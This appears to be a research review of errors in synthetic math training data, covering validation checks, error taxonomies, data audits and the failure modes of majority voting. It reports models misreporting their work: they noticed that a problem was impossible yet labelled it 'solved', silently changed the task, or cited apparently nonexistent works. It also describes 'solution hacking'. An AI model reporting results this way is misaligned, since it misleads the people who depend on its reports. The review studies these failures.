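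When the prompt suggested that the problem might be unsolvable, Gemini's rate rose to 96% and GPT-4's rose from 31% to 63%. Some of this improvement may come from the models merely agreeing with the hint, but it suggests that many of the failures occurred because the models assumed the problem was valid.

### What newer models do

The best current models reject many more impossible problems, though results vary widely. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 99 advanced mathematics questions that reviewers had turned down because they contained contradictions, lacked assumptions or had no unique answer. A model had to diagnose the flaw to get credit. GLM-5 did best, at 49%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 44% and GPT-5 at 43%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 27%, and one large Qwen3 model only 3%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores more steadily on the sound problems than on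 the ill-posed ones.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment for which the researchers wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is sound, and the other has a changed value or premise that makes it physically impossible. Models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt contained no warning about flaws. GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2.

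Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 of them the model answered a corrected version and reported the original as solved. In one problem, for instance, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads lift the left end, but a gauge reading shows that end moving down. Fable 5.1 noted the inconsistency, ignored the reading and gave the solution for a beam that lifts.

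A pipeline that extracts only the final answer would store the impossible problem with the answer to a different one, although an engineer who read the whole reply would see the mismatch. In five of the 11 cases, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured part of the reply.

Yang and Wang also changed the status "cannot solve" to "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. In this second trial, Opus 5 rejected 30 problems, up from 12, and Opus 4.8 rejected 30, up from 9. But Opus 4.8 also solved fewer of the sound problems, 19 instead of 24. Results varied between runs even with the original wording, under which Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 problems before the run in which it rejected 12. A single test is therefore weak evidence of how reliably a model will reject bad problems in a pipeline.

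### Checking the question in five stages

A pipeline can also check a question before anyone tries to solve it. In *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, Shen, Wong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to split each question into its conditions and its goal, the quantity to be found. The question must then pass five stages.

To test the method, the researchers built ValiMath, a set of 2,147 generated questions with hand-checked labels. Of the questions, 1,299 are sound and 848 are flawed. The table shows how many of the flawed questions belong to each stage and how the tank problem from the first section fares. That problem asks how long a tank takes to fill when it drains faster than water flows in.

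| Stage | Requirement | Flawed questions in ValiMath | Tank problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions | It is a mathematics question, with no misleading instructions and no leaked answer | 143 | Passes |
| 2. Language | Spelling, grammar and formatting are correct | 119 | Passes |
| 3. Single conditions | Each condition is possible by itself | 171 | Passes |
| 4. Conditions together | No conditions contradict each other | 300 | Should fail |
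| 5. Completeness | The goal follows from the conditions | 115 | Should fail if it gets this far |

For example, the third stage rejects a square plot with an area of −325 square metres. The tank problem passes that stage because its capacity of 200 litres and its flows of 12 and 15 litres a minute are all possible.

The fourth stage should catch the tank problem, but only if the model lists "the tank fills" as a condition, which the question implies but doesn't state. If the model treats "how long does the tank take to fill?" only as a goal, the remaining conditions are compatible, since a tank can drain faster than it fills.

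The fifth stage is then a second chance to catch the flaw, because no filling time follows from the stated rates. But the model has to work through the problem to determine this, and if it repeats the faulty solution's mistake, it will conclude that the conditions are sufficient.

Shen and colleagues measure success by precision, the share of accepted questions that are sound, and recall, the share of sound questions that the check accepts. When two models both had to approve a question, precision was 89.6% and recall was 62.7%. They accepted 910 questions, 95 of them flawed, and rejected 484 sound ones. Accepting every question would have given 60.5% precision. Requiring five models to agree raised precision to 92.4% but cut recall to 50.8%, and the five models still accepted 54 flawed questions.

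Much of this performance comes from the models rather than the stages. When o4-mini judged each question directly, its precision was 78.9%, compared with 80.9% in the five-stage version. Going by the reported scores, the stages improved recall more, from about 76% to 86%.

Leaving out the fourth stage lowered o4-mini's precision by only 2 percentage points, although contradictions are the most common flaw in ValiMath. Either the other stages catch many of the same questions, or the fourth stage misses many contradictions. Shen and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

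## Kinds of error and how often they occur

The five-stage check covers only questions, but the MathDebugger benchmark also covers answers. Liang and colleagues first posted it in 2025 as MathClean and have since revised it. It contains 2,000 sound questions, 2,000 faulty ones and 2,000 answers, 610 of which are wrong.

### Faulty questions and faulty answers

MathDebugger has four types of faulty question. The examples below are shortened from the prompts that the researchers used to produce such questions.

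| Type | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | The wording is ungrammatical or ambiguous, misuses a term or buries the problem in irrelevant detail | Find the perimeter of a square with a radius of 10 cm |
| Missing conditions | The solver lacks necessary information | A rectangle is twice as long as it is wide. Find its area |
| Contradiction | The conditions conflict | A square has 5 cm sides and a 30 cm perimeter. Find its area |
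| Unrealistic | The scenario or the result makes no sense in the real world | Find how long a car takes to drive to the Moon |

Some of these questions are well-posed. One example of an expression error includes a car's color and the driver's age in a question about how far the car travels in two hours at 60 km/h. The answer is still 120 km. An example meant to be unrealistic describes a train with ten carriages that hold an average of 32.5 passengers. This is possible because an average need not be a whole number, and the full train would carry 325 people.

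Wrong answers fall into three types. In a logic error, the method or reasoning is invalid. In a computation error, the equation is right but the arithmetic or algebra is wrong. In an expression error, the method and calculations are correct, but the answer is incomplete or unclear.

An item can fit several types. For example, the tank problem contradicts itself, and its literal answer of −66.7 minutes is also unrealistic. MathDebugger's annotators therefore solve each item and label only the first fault they meet on a valid line of reasoning. For the tank problem, that is arguably the contradiction, which appears as soon as one compares the two rates. Similarly, if a solution starts from an equation that conflicts with the problem and later adds 5 + 5 + 2 to get 10, it counts as a logic error. This rule gives each item a single label but hides how many mistakes the item contains.

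Thirty graduate students in science and engineering labelled the items, and ten reviewers checked them. Liang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether an item was correct was 0.87 or 0.88 for material derived from the grade-school GSM8K collection and 0.72 to 0.76 for material derived from the harder MATH collection. Kappa for individual types of error ranged from 0.69, for contradictions in MATH-derived questions, to 0.91, for computation errors in GSM8K-derived answers.

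Of the 610 wrong answers, 317 (52%) have logic errors, 232 (38%) computation errors and 61 (10%) expression errors. These are not natural error rates, because the researchers kept an answer only if the question was sound and the answer had at most one typical error. The three models that wrote the answers are also old, and one has just 1.5 billion parameters. The mix of faulty questions is even more artificial, because the researchers asked models to produce particular faults and put 500 questions of each type in the benchmark.

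### How well models spotted the faults

Liang and colleagues asked 14 language models whether each item was correct. The table gives the accuracy of eight of them, in percent. For comparison, the first row shows the score a model would get by calling every item correct, calculated from the make-up of the benchmark.

| Model | Questions, easier | Questions, harder | Answers, easier | Answers, harder |
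|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.6 | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.3 | 75.9 | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| o1 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| o3 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.4 | 72.5 | 80.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.8 | 62.5 | 76.3 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.3 | 73.8 | 82.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4 | 57.8 | 67.3 | 58.4 |

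The scores for answers overstate how well the models detect wrong ones, because most of the answers are correct. On the easier answers, only three of the 14 models scored higher than they would have by calling every answer correct. The F1 score for wrong answers is more informative, because it is high only if a model catches most of them and raises few false alarms. In a set of repeated runs with 78.1% accuracy on answers, this F1 score was only 43.1 out of 100.

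Naming the type of error was even harder for answers. Even when the prompt said that an answer was wrong, the best model, o3, chose the right type only about 64% of the time, while always choosing "logic" would have scored about 52%. For questions, which had four types to choose from, the best score was 79%. All these models are now far behind current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a filter built today would work.

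### Errors in single steps

In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) classify individual steps instead of whole solutions, and distinguish six types of hallucination. A step can conflict with the information in the problem (context inconsistency), with an earlier step (logical inconsistency) or with the user's instructions (instruction inconsistency). It can also contain a calculation error, contradict a known fact (factual inconsistency) or rely on a claim that nobody can verify (fabrication).

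These types do not match MathDebugger's. The table applies both sets of definitions to made-up mistakes in the sound version of the tank problem. In that version, 15 litres flow in and 12 drain out each minute, so the 200-litre tank fills in about 66.7 minutes.

| Mistake | MathDebugger | FG-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the flows to get 27 litres a minute | Logic | Context inconsistency |
| Calculates 200 ÷ 3 as 60 | Computation | Calculation error |
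| Finds 66.7 minutes, then copies it as 76.6 | Computation | Logical inconsistency |
| Assumes that 5 litres evaporate | Logic | Fabrication |
| Gives the correct time in hours, although the user asked for minutes | Expression | Instruction inconsistency |

The term "logic error" therefore covers an invalid method in one scheme and an inconsistency between two steps in the other. Two teams applying these schemes to the same solutions could report quite different shares of logic errors even if they agreed on what every mistake was.

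FG-PRM does not show how common each of its error types is either. Most of its examples come from Llama-3-70B, which was prompted to insert each type of error into correct solutions. Five researchers also labelled errors that ChatGPT made without being prompted to, but they collected the same number of solutions, 50, for each type.

The subject affects which errors are common. *ProJudge* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,400 solutions in several scientific disciplines, some with images. Reasoning errors were the most frequent, especially in competition problems, but knowledge errors were more prominent in biology and chemistry. MathDebugger has no separate class for false facts, so it would poorly describe data where they are common.

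Expert annotators may also struggle to apply fine distinctions. In an initial trial for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators examined 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the first wrong step. Three-quarters of their judgments about the type of error used just two of the available categories, and the researchers dropped error types from the main study.

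### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Answer matching does not remove solutions that reach the right answer through invalid steps, like the dice solution in the first section with its impossible rolls.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, measured how common such solutions are. Experts looked for the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with a wrong step rose steeply with difficulty:

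| Source of problems | Correct answers examined | Share with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 51.8% |

Some of these errors are milder than the impossible dice rolls, because the experts also counted a missing justification if it affected the solution's validity. However, the true shares could be higher. Three experts first judged each solution, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on 80% of the sound ones but only 48% of the faulty ones, so the discarded solutions were probably faulty more often than the rest.

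Full proofs set a stricter standard. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with experience of olympiad mathematics graded 5,062 proofs by six models and found 43% of them correct. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If judges make mistakes independently, this implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time.

On 112 of the problems, all with definite final answers, the researchers compared the models' accuracy with and without requiring a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found the answers about equally well, but requiring a proof lowered Gemini's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. A generator's score on a final-answer test is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the solutions it would contribute to a training set.

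The more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included only 114 statements that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

The problem persists in newer models. In their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answer 79 physics questions once, producing 237 solutions. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. This standard was more lenient than ProcessBench's because it did not count an omitted proof as an error. The figure is also somewhat uncertain because physicists examined only 174 of the 237 solutions, although language models examined all of them, and the lead author decided the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

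### Valid shortcuts and invalid ones

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) count a different but overlapping set of solutions. They call it "solution hacking" when a model reaches a correct answer by guessing, searching or fitting a remembered formula on a problem that calls for a derivation. On competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam, the share of correct answers that were hacked ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

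Some of these solutions are mathematically sound. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimates their size from the sixth root, tests nearby numbers and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Prime factorization is unique, so the match proves that the answer is right. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model avoids the intended number theory. In training data, this is a less serious fault than a false step, although a student model would learn to search for answers instead of deriving them.

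Ren and colleagues counted hacked solutions using a panel of language models, which they had first tested on 300 solutions labelled by experts in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The panel missed 39% of the solutions that the experts considered hacked and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. Because misses outnumbered false alarms, the researchers treat their rates as lower bounds.

That conclusion depends on how common hacking is. The researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the test, and the experts considered 35% of them hacked. If *h* is the true share of hacked solutions, the panel misses hacks in 0.39*h* of all solutions and wrongly flags 0.17(1 − *h*). The two are equal when *h* is about 0.30. If the panel's error rates were the same everywhere, false alarms would outnumber misses below that point, and a low measured rate such as Gemini's 8.2% would overstate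 the true rate. But the error rates seem to vary with difficulty, because the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems.

### Audits of training data

Benchmarks such as ProcessBench use problems that people wrote, so finding out how often generated training data is wrong requires checking a sample of it.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (*DataGen*, 2024) had GPT-4 write new problems in the style of GSM8K and found that only 44% of the labels were correct. They then had the model write a program to solve each problem and replaced the label whenever the program gave a different answer, which raised the share of correct labels to about 90%. Human reviewers attributed 41% of the errors in the generated problems to wrong answers, 39% to the questions themselves and 20% to formatting. Current generators make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did on problems of this level.

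The following table summarizes newer audits. In each case, "faulty" has the meaning given in the third column.

| Material | Judge and sample | What counted as faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathReasoning, problems | Qwen3-235B; 38,272 problems | Unsuitable for automatic grading or for comparing solutions | 11.7% |
| Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4, solutions | Claude Fable 5.1; 1,000 solutions | Not fully correct | 7.7% |
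| The same set | GPT-5.6 Sol; 1,000 solutions | Not fully correct | 22.2% |
| DASD, solutions | GPT-5.6 Sol; 1,000 solutions | Not fully correct | 27.5% |
| Synthetic programming tasks | People; 150 tasks | Task not well defined | 10.0% |
| The same tasks | People; 150 tasks | Reference solution incorrect | 12.7% |
| Synthetic test problems in mathematics | Students; 200 problems | Item not accurate | 1.0% |

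*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports an audit of OpenMathReasoning, a large collection of math problems. The judging model examined every problem four times under a deliberately pessimistic rule and removed 4,471. Some of these may be mathematically sound. For example, it removed 52 mainly because of trouble with equivalent forms of the answer.

*ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) audited Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4 and DASD, two training sets in which models wrote the solutions but most of the problems came from people. The two models that judged the solutions differed mainly in how many they called partly correct. In the Nemotron set, Claude Fable 5.1 called 5.7% of the solutions partly correct and 1.3% incorrect, while GPT-5.6 Sol called 16.4% partly correct and 5.7% incorrect.

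The researchers also had the same models judge 1,000 solutions from their own dataset of research-level problems, most of which are still open according to the dataset's labels. The judges considered only 4.3% and 3.7% of these solutions correct. The researchers read 100 solutions themselves and found that 25 did not attempt the problem. Of these, 21 listed related work and declared the problem open, while the other four changed the task without saying so, which made them look like solutions. In a separate trial with 500 problems, 38% of one model's responses cited works that did not seem to exist, but this fell to 7% when the prompt demanded a genuine attempt.

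*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming pipeline in which models write the tasks, solutions and tests. The pipeline labels each test by majority vote over the outputs of several candidate solutions. In the researchers' audit, 87.3% of these labels were correct, compared with 94.7% when the same kind of vote was used on tasks from an existing collection of real competition problems. One possible reason for the gap is that vague generated tasks allow more than one reasonable output.

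The low rate in the last row comes from *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), which describes problems generated to test models rather than train them. After language models had checked the problems, students reviewed 100 in the style of GSM8K and 100 in the style of MATH, and judged 99 of each accurate. Only one student looked at each problem. Rates can be much higher outside mathematics and code. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports clear factual errors in 11 of 40 generated answers about studying abroad.

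### Why the rates are hard to compare

Audits can count faulty problems, solutions or labels, but adding these counts together may count the same item more than once. In the programming audit, 10% of tasks were not well defined and 12.7% had an incorrect reference solution. The share of pairs with at least one of these faults could be anywhere from 12.7%, if every badly defined task also had an incorrect solution, to 22.7%, if no task had both faults.

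Auditors also apply different standards. For *EDUMATH* (2025), teachers rated 3,012 generated word problems on whether they were solvable, accurate, suited to the classroom and matched to the curriculum, so a problem could fail without any mathematical error. Changing the judge raised the error rate for the Nemotron set from 7.7% to 22.2%, even with the same solutions and instructions.

Human reference answers do not fully settle such disagreements, because some are wrong. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the supplied answers were wrong or physically impossible. Automatic graders can closely match people on average and still misjudge individual solutions. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the average marks an automatic grader gave 14 models had a correlation with human experts' marks of 0.96 on basic problems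 and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends that people check individual grades.

Filtering changes the rates too. The programming pipeline discards about 37% of its tasks because GPT-5 fails every attempt at them, on the assumption that most are ambiguous or incomplete. An audit after such a filter measures the error rate in the student model's training data, which can be low even if the generator is unreliable. Measuring the generator's own error rate requires an audit before the filter.

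The small samples also add uncertainty. In the programming data, 19 of 150 solutions were incorrect, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 19% for the share of incorrect solutions. The interval for the study-abroad advice is wider, from 16% to 43%. Neither interval accounts for mistakes by the judges.

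## Why agreement among a model's answers does not show that they are right

Many pipelines label generated problems by majority vote, also called self-consistency. This works if wrong attempts rarely make the same mistake.

### Why more votes usually help

Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question *n* times, where *n* is odd, and that each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if more than half of the attempts are. The probability of that is:

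P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* attempts are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* they are. With three attempts and *p* = 0.6, the sum is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, slightly higher than the 0.6 for a single attempt. The probability that the majority is right rises to about 75% with 11 attempts, 87% with 31 and 98% with 101. If *p* is 0.4 instead, the same figures give the probability that the majority is wrong.

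When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 35% of attempts are right and the rest are spread evenly over 13 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 5%, and a vote among 32 attempts almost always picks the right answer.

### When more votes make the label worse

The result changes if the wrong answers are concentrated. Suppose a model gives the right answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the other 20% scattered over many different answers. Over *n* attempts, the wrong answer's expected lead over the right one is 0.1*n* votes. The standard deviation of that lead is about 0.89√*n*, which grows more slowly than the lead itself, so with enough attempts the wrong answer is almost certain to get the most votes. The table gives the approximate chance that each of these two answers gets the most votes. The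 remainder is ties or, for a single attempt, other wrong answers.

| Attempts | Right answer wins | Common wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 45% |
| 32 | 23% | 70% |
| 100 | 12% | 86% |
| 400 | 1% | 99% |

The attempts in this example are still independent, but the model's most likely answer is now wrong, so more sampling only makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer. A model's average accuracy does not show how often its most likely answer is wrong. A model that is right in 60% of all attempts might be right 60% of the time on every question, in which case voting helps on all of them. Or it might always solve 60% of the questions and never solve the others, in which case voting changes nothing.

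The tank problem, in which water drains faster than it flows in, could easily produce such a vote. Suppose that 35% of attempts conclude that the tank never fills, while 45% use the difference between the flows and answer 66.7 minutes. The rest might ignore the drain (16.7 minutes), add the flows (7.4 minutes) or make some other mistake. The label would then probably be 66.7 minutes, and reinforcement learning would reward a student model for making the same mistake.

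The answer format can make this worse. Every attempt with the slip ends in the same number, but the sound attempts might end in "never", "no solution" or "the tank stays empty". If the answer matcher treats these as different answers, the sound attempts split their vote.

A pipeline could reject any label that gets less than half of the votes. With many attempts, this rule would usually reject the label of 66.7 minutes, because its share of the votes would be close to 45%. The rule would not help if 60% of the attempts made the same mistake.

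### Agreement on hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered all 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of the science test GPQA, at least 64 times. Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single attempt with that of a vote among 64.

Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting can help much more on one question than it hurts on another. If a model is right in 10% of its attempts at a question, voting can lower its accuracy there by at most 10 percentage points, but if it is right in 45% and the right answer is its most common one, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 55. The share of questions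 harmed therefore makes voting look worse than it was overall. For someone who needs labels, it matters more that over 60% of these would have been wrong.

Bahuguna also tested whether a pipeline could tell which votes had produced the right answer. Low agreement, the obvious warning sign, was not a reliable sign of a wrong answer. The table shows how often the most common answer was right at each level of agreement.

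| Share of attempts giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to just under 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to just under 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Qwen's answers were somewhat more likely to be right when agreement was high, but almost half of its high-agreement answers were still wrong. High agreement made no clear difference for Llama, which is less surprising because that model did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna does not explain why agreement failed to indicate correctness.

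A second possible warning sign is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is high when the next token is hard to predict. Averaged over a whole solution, however, entropy mostly reflected how predictable the wording was and gave little information about the answer. The solutions averaged about 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter, and leaving that token out barely changed the average.

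Looking at the answer token alone did not solve the problem. Even when an attempt disagreed with the majority, the model typically preferred its chosen letter to the next best by odds of more than 700 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter. Across the whole test, right answers had very high confidence slightly more often than wrong ones, but Bahuguna found no such difference among attempts at the same question. A pipeline choosing between conflicting answers needs this second comparison.

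Larger models can repeat the same answer more often without being right more often. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA Diamond, the full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself less but was about as accurate. Prompting it to reason step by step cut the share of its high-agreement answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in every condition, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, out of a maximum of 1.

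These models are old, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain can be just as stable. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions in several versions, for example reworded, translated or with the answer options reordered. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Rewording a question and asking again would not have exposed these errors.

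### Votes on training problems

Tests like GPQA are harder than most training data. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested voting on 29,434 mathematics problems meant for training. Qwen3-4B attempted each problem eight times with its reasoning mode off. If at least half of the attempts gave the same answer, the researchers counted the vote as usable and compared that answer with the known solution. Of the problems, 9% had no usable vote. The vote was right on 87% of the rest.

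The researchers then selected the 9,218 problems on which at most six of the eight attempts agreed, because the model still had something to learn from those. Of these, 28% had no usable vote, and the usable votes were right only 69% of the time, so only about half of the selected problems would have received a correct label.

Chen and colleagues chose these problems for their low agreement, so we would expect lower accuracy on them if agreement is at all related to correctness. Their figures imply that votes were right about 93% of the time when seven or eight attempts agreed. Agreement was a useful signal here, but over a thousand of the roughly 20,000 high-agreement problems would still have received a wrong label. A pipeline that keeps only high-agreement problems gets cleaner labels but loses many of the problems the student could learn the most from.

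Chen and colleagues use a simple model to explain why repeated attempts at hard problems produce different answers. Suppose that a problem has *k* steps, that the model gets each step right with a probability of at most *p̄*, and that any difference in the steps leads to a different final answer. Two attempts then agree with a probability of at most *p̄*^*k*. For 20 steps and a *p̄* of 90%, this limit is about 12%.

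The same calculation suggests that attempts at an easy problem will rarely agree on a wrong answer. If a language model gets a one-step problem right 70% of the time, the chance that at least six of eight attempts give the same wrong answer is below 4%. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and Chen and colleagues note that it leaves out systematic errors. In one of their examples, six of eight attempts contained the same mistake, so the majority vote was wrong.

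Majority votes did much worse in *Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a study of video reasoning. Programs generated simple videos, such as billiard balls hitting cushions, and recorded every event, so the researchers knew the right answer to each question. Two Qwen3-VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, answered each question eight times during training. The researchers used the programs' answers as labels, then calculated what a majority vote would have produced for each of the 7,420 groups of eight answers.

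| Result of the vote | Share of groups |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | 52.5% |
| of which: at least one attempt was right | 26.3% |
| of which: all eight attempts gave the same wrong option | 14.8% |
| Tie, so no label | 8.8% |

The groups in the third row are the hardest for a filter to remove, because even a rule requiring unanimous agreement would keep them. They were less common for the larger model (8.3%) than for the smaller one (21.3%), but the larger model's votes were still wrong in 48.2% of groups.

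These rates are a poor guide to ordinary mathematics problems, because the models were weak at the task and the training favored questions that they sometimes got wrong. The study does show that a vote can fail on about half of the questions in a realistic training run, and that the votes themselves would not reveal the failures.

### Asking different models

If one model keeps making the same mistake, asking several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and one from 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the first collection, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second collection, the figures were 42% and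 13%.

Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A panel of the best available models may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

Some of this overlap could arise because certain wrong answers are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating from other models how attractive each question's wrong answers were. Tieman and Markou studied 38 models on ten tests and used a score on which 0 means no more shared errors than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum.

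The researchers measured how alike two models were by how much space a compression program could save when it compressed their answers to unrelated open-ended prompts together. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce shared errors but does not remove them.

For labelling, the worst case is a wrong answer that the whole panel agrees on. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) calls the frequency of this case the shared-error floor and derives it from how often the models err, how strongly their errors tend to occur on the same problems, and how often a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer.

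Suppose four models are each wrong on 30% of problems and, when wrong, give the most tempting wrong answer half of the time. If their errors are independent, all four give that answer on (0.3 × 0.5)⁴, or about 0.05%, of problems. If they are always wrong on the same problems but choose their wrong answers independently, the share is 0.3 × 0.5⁴, or about 1.9%. If they are always wrong on the same problems and always give the same wrong answer, they agree on a wrong answer on 30% of problems.

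Liu tested the idea with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Liu compared two ways of choosing among them: a vote among the 12, and a vote among the four models, each of which solved the problem once. The last column gives the measured shared-error floor.

| Test | Vote within one model | Vote across models | All models agree on one wrong answer |
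|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

The largest gain is on AIME 2024, but it amounts to six problems, since that test has only 30. The gain on OlympiadBench, with 674 problems, is stronger evidence. On GPQA the difference could be due to chance.

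Voting across models probably works better on mathematics problems with numerical answers than on multiple-choice questions, because a numerical problem has many more possible wrong answers. Studies based on multiple-choice tests may therefore overstate how often models would agree on a wrong label for a mathematics problem. Having more possible answers helps less with errors like the one in the tank problem, where every model that drops the minus sign gets the same number.

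A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that erred on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a plain vote scored 52.2% and the best single model scored 55.6%. A trained system that weighed the models' answers reached 60.3%. Such a system needs training on questions with known answers, which removes part of the appeal of voting.

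### What voting does well

Despite these failures, voting has advantages. It needs no human labels or separately trained verifier, and a pipeline that already samples many solutions can count their answers with almost no extra computation. Voting also tends to raise accuracy. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) compared votes with single answers for up to four models on six tests of mathematics, science and engineering, and the vote was more accurate in every case. For GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 89.2% on MATH-500 and from 48.7% to 59.7% on AIME 2024.

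Tong and Gong also checked the problems on which GPT-4.1-mini's answers were consistent enough for their system to treat the majority answer as a label:

| Test | Problems with a consistent answer | Votes right on these | Votes right on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 442 of 500 | 96.8% | 89.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 18 of 30 | 94.4% | 59.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 17 of 30 | 76.5% | 53.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 159 of 198 | 79.9% | 72.0% |
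| MMLU-Pro Physics | 181 of 200 | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | 165 of 200 | 83.0% | 72.3% |

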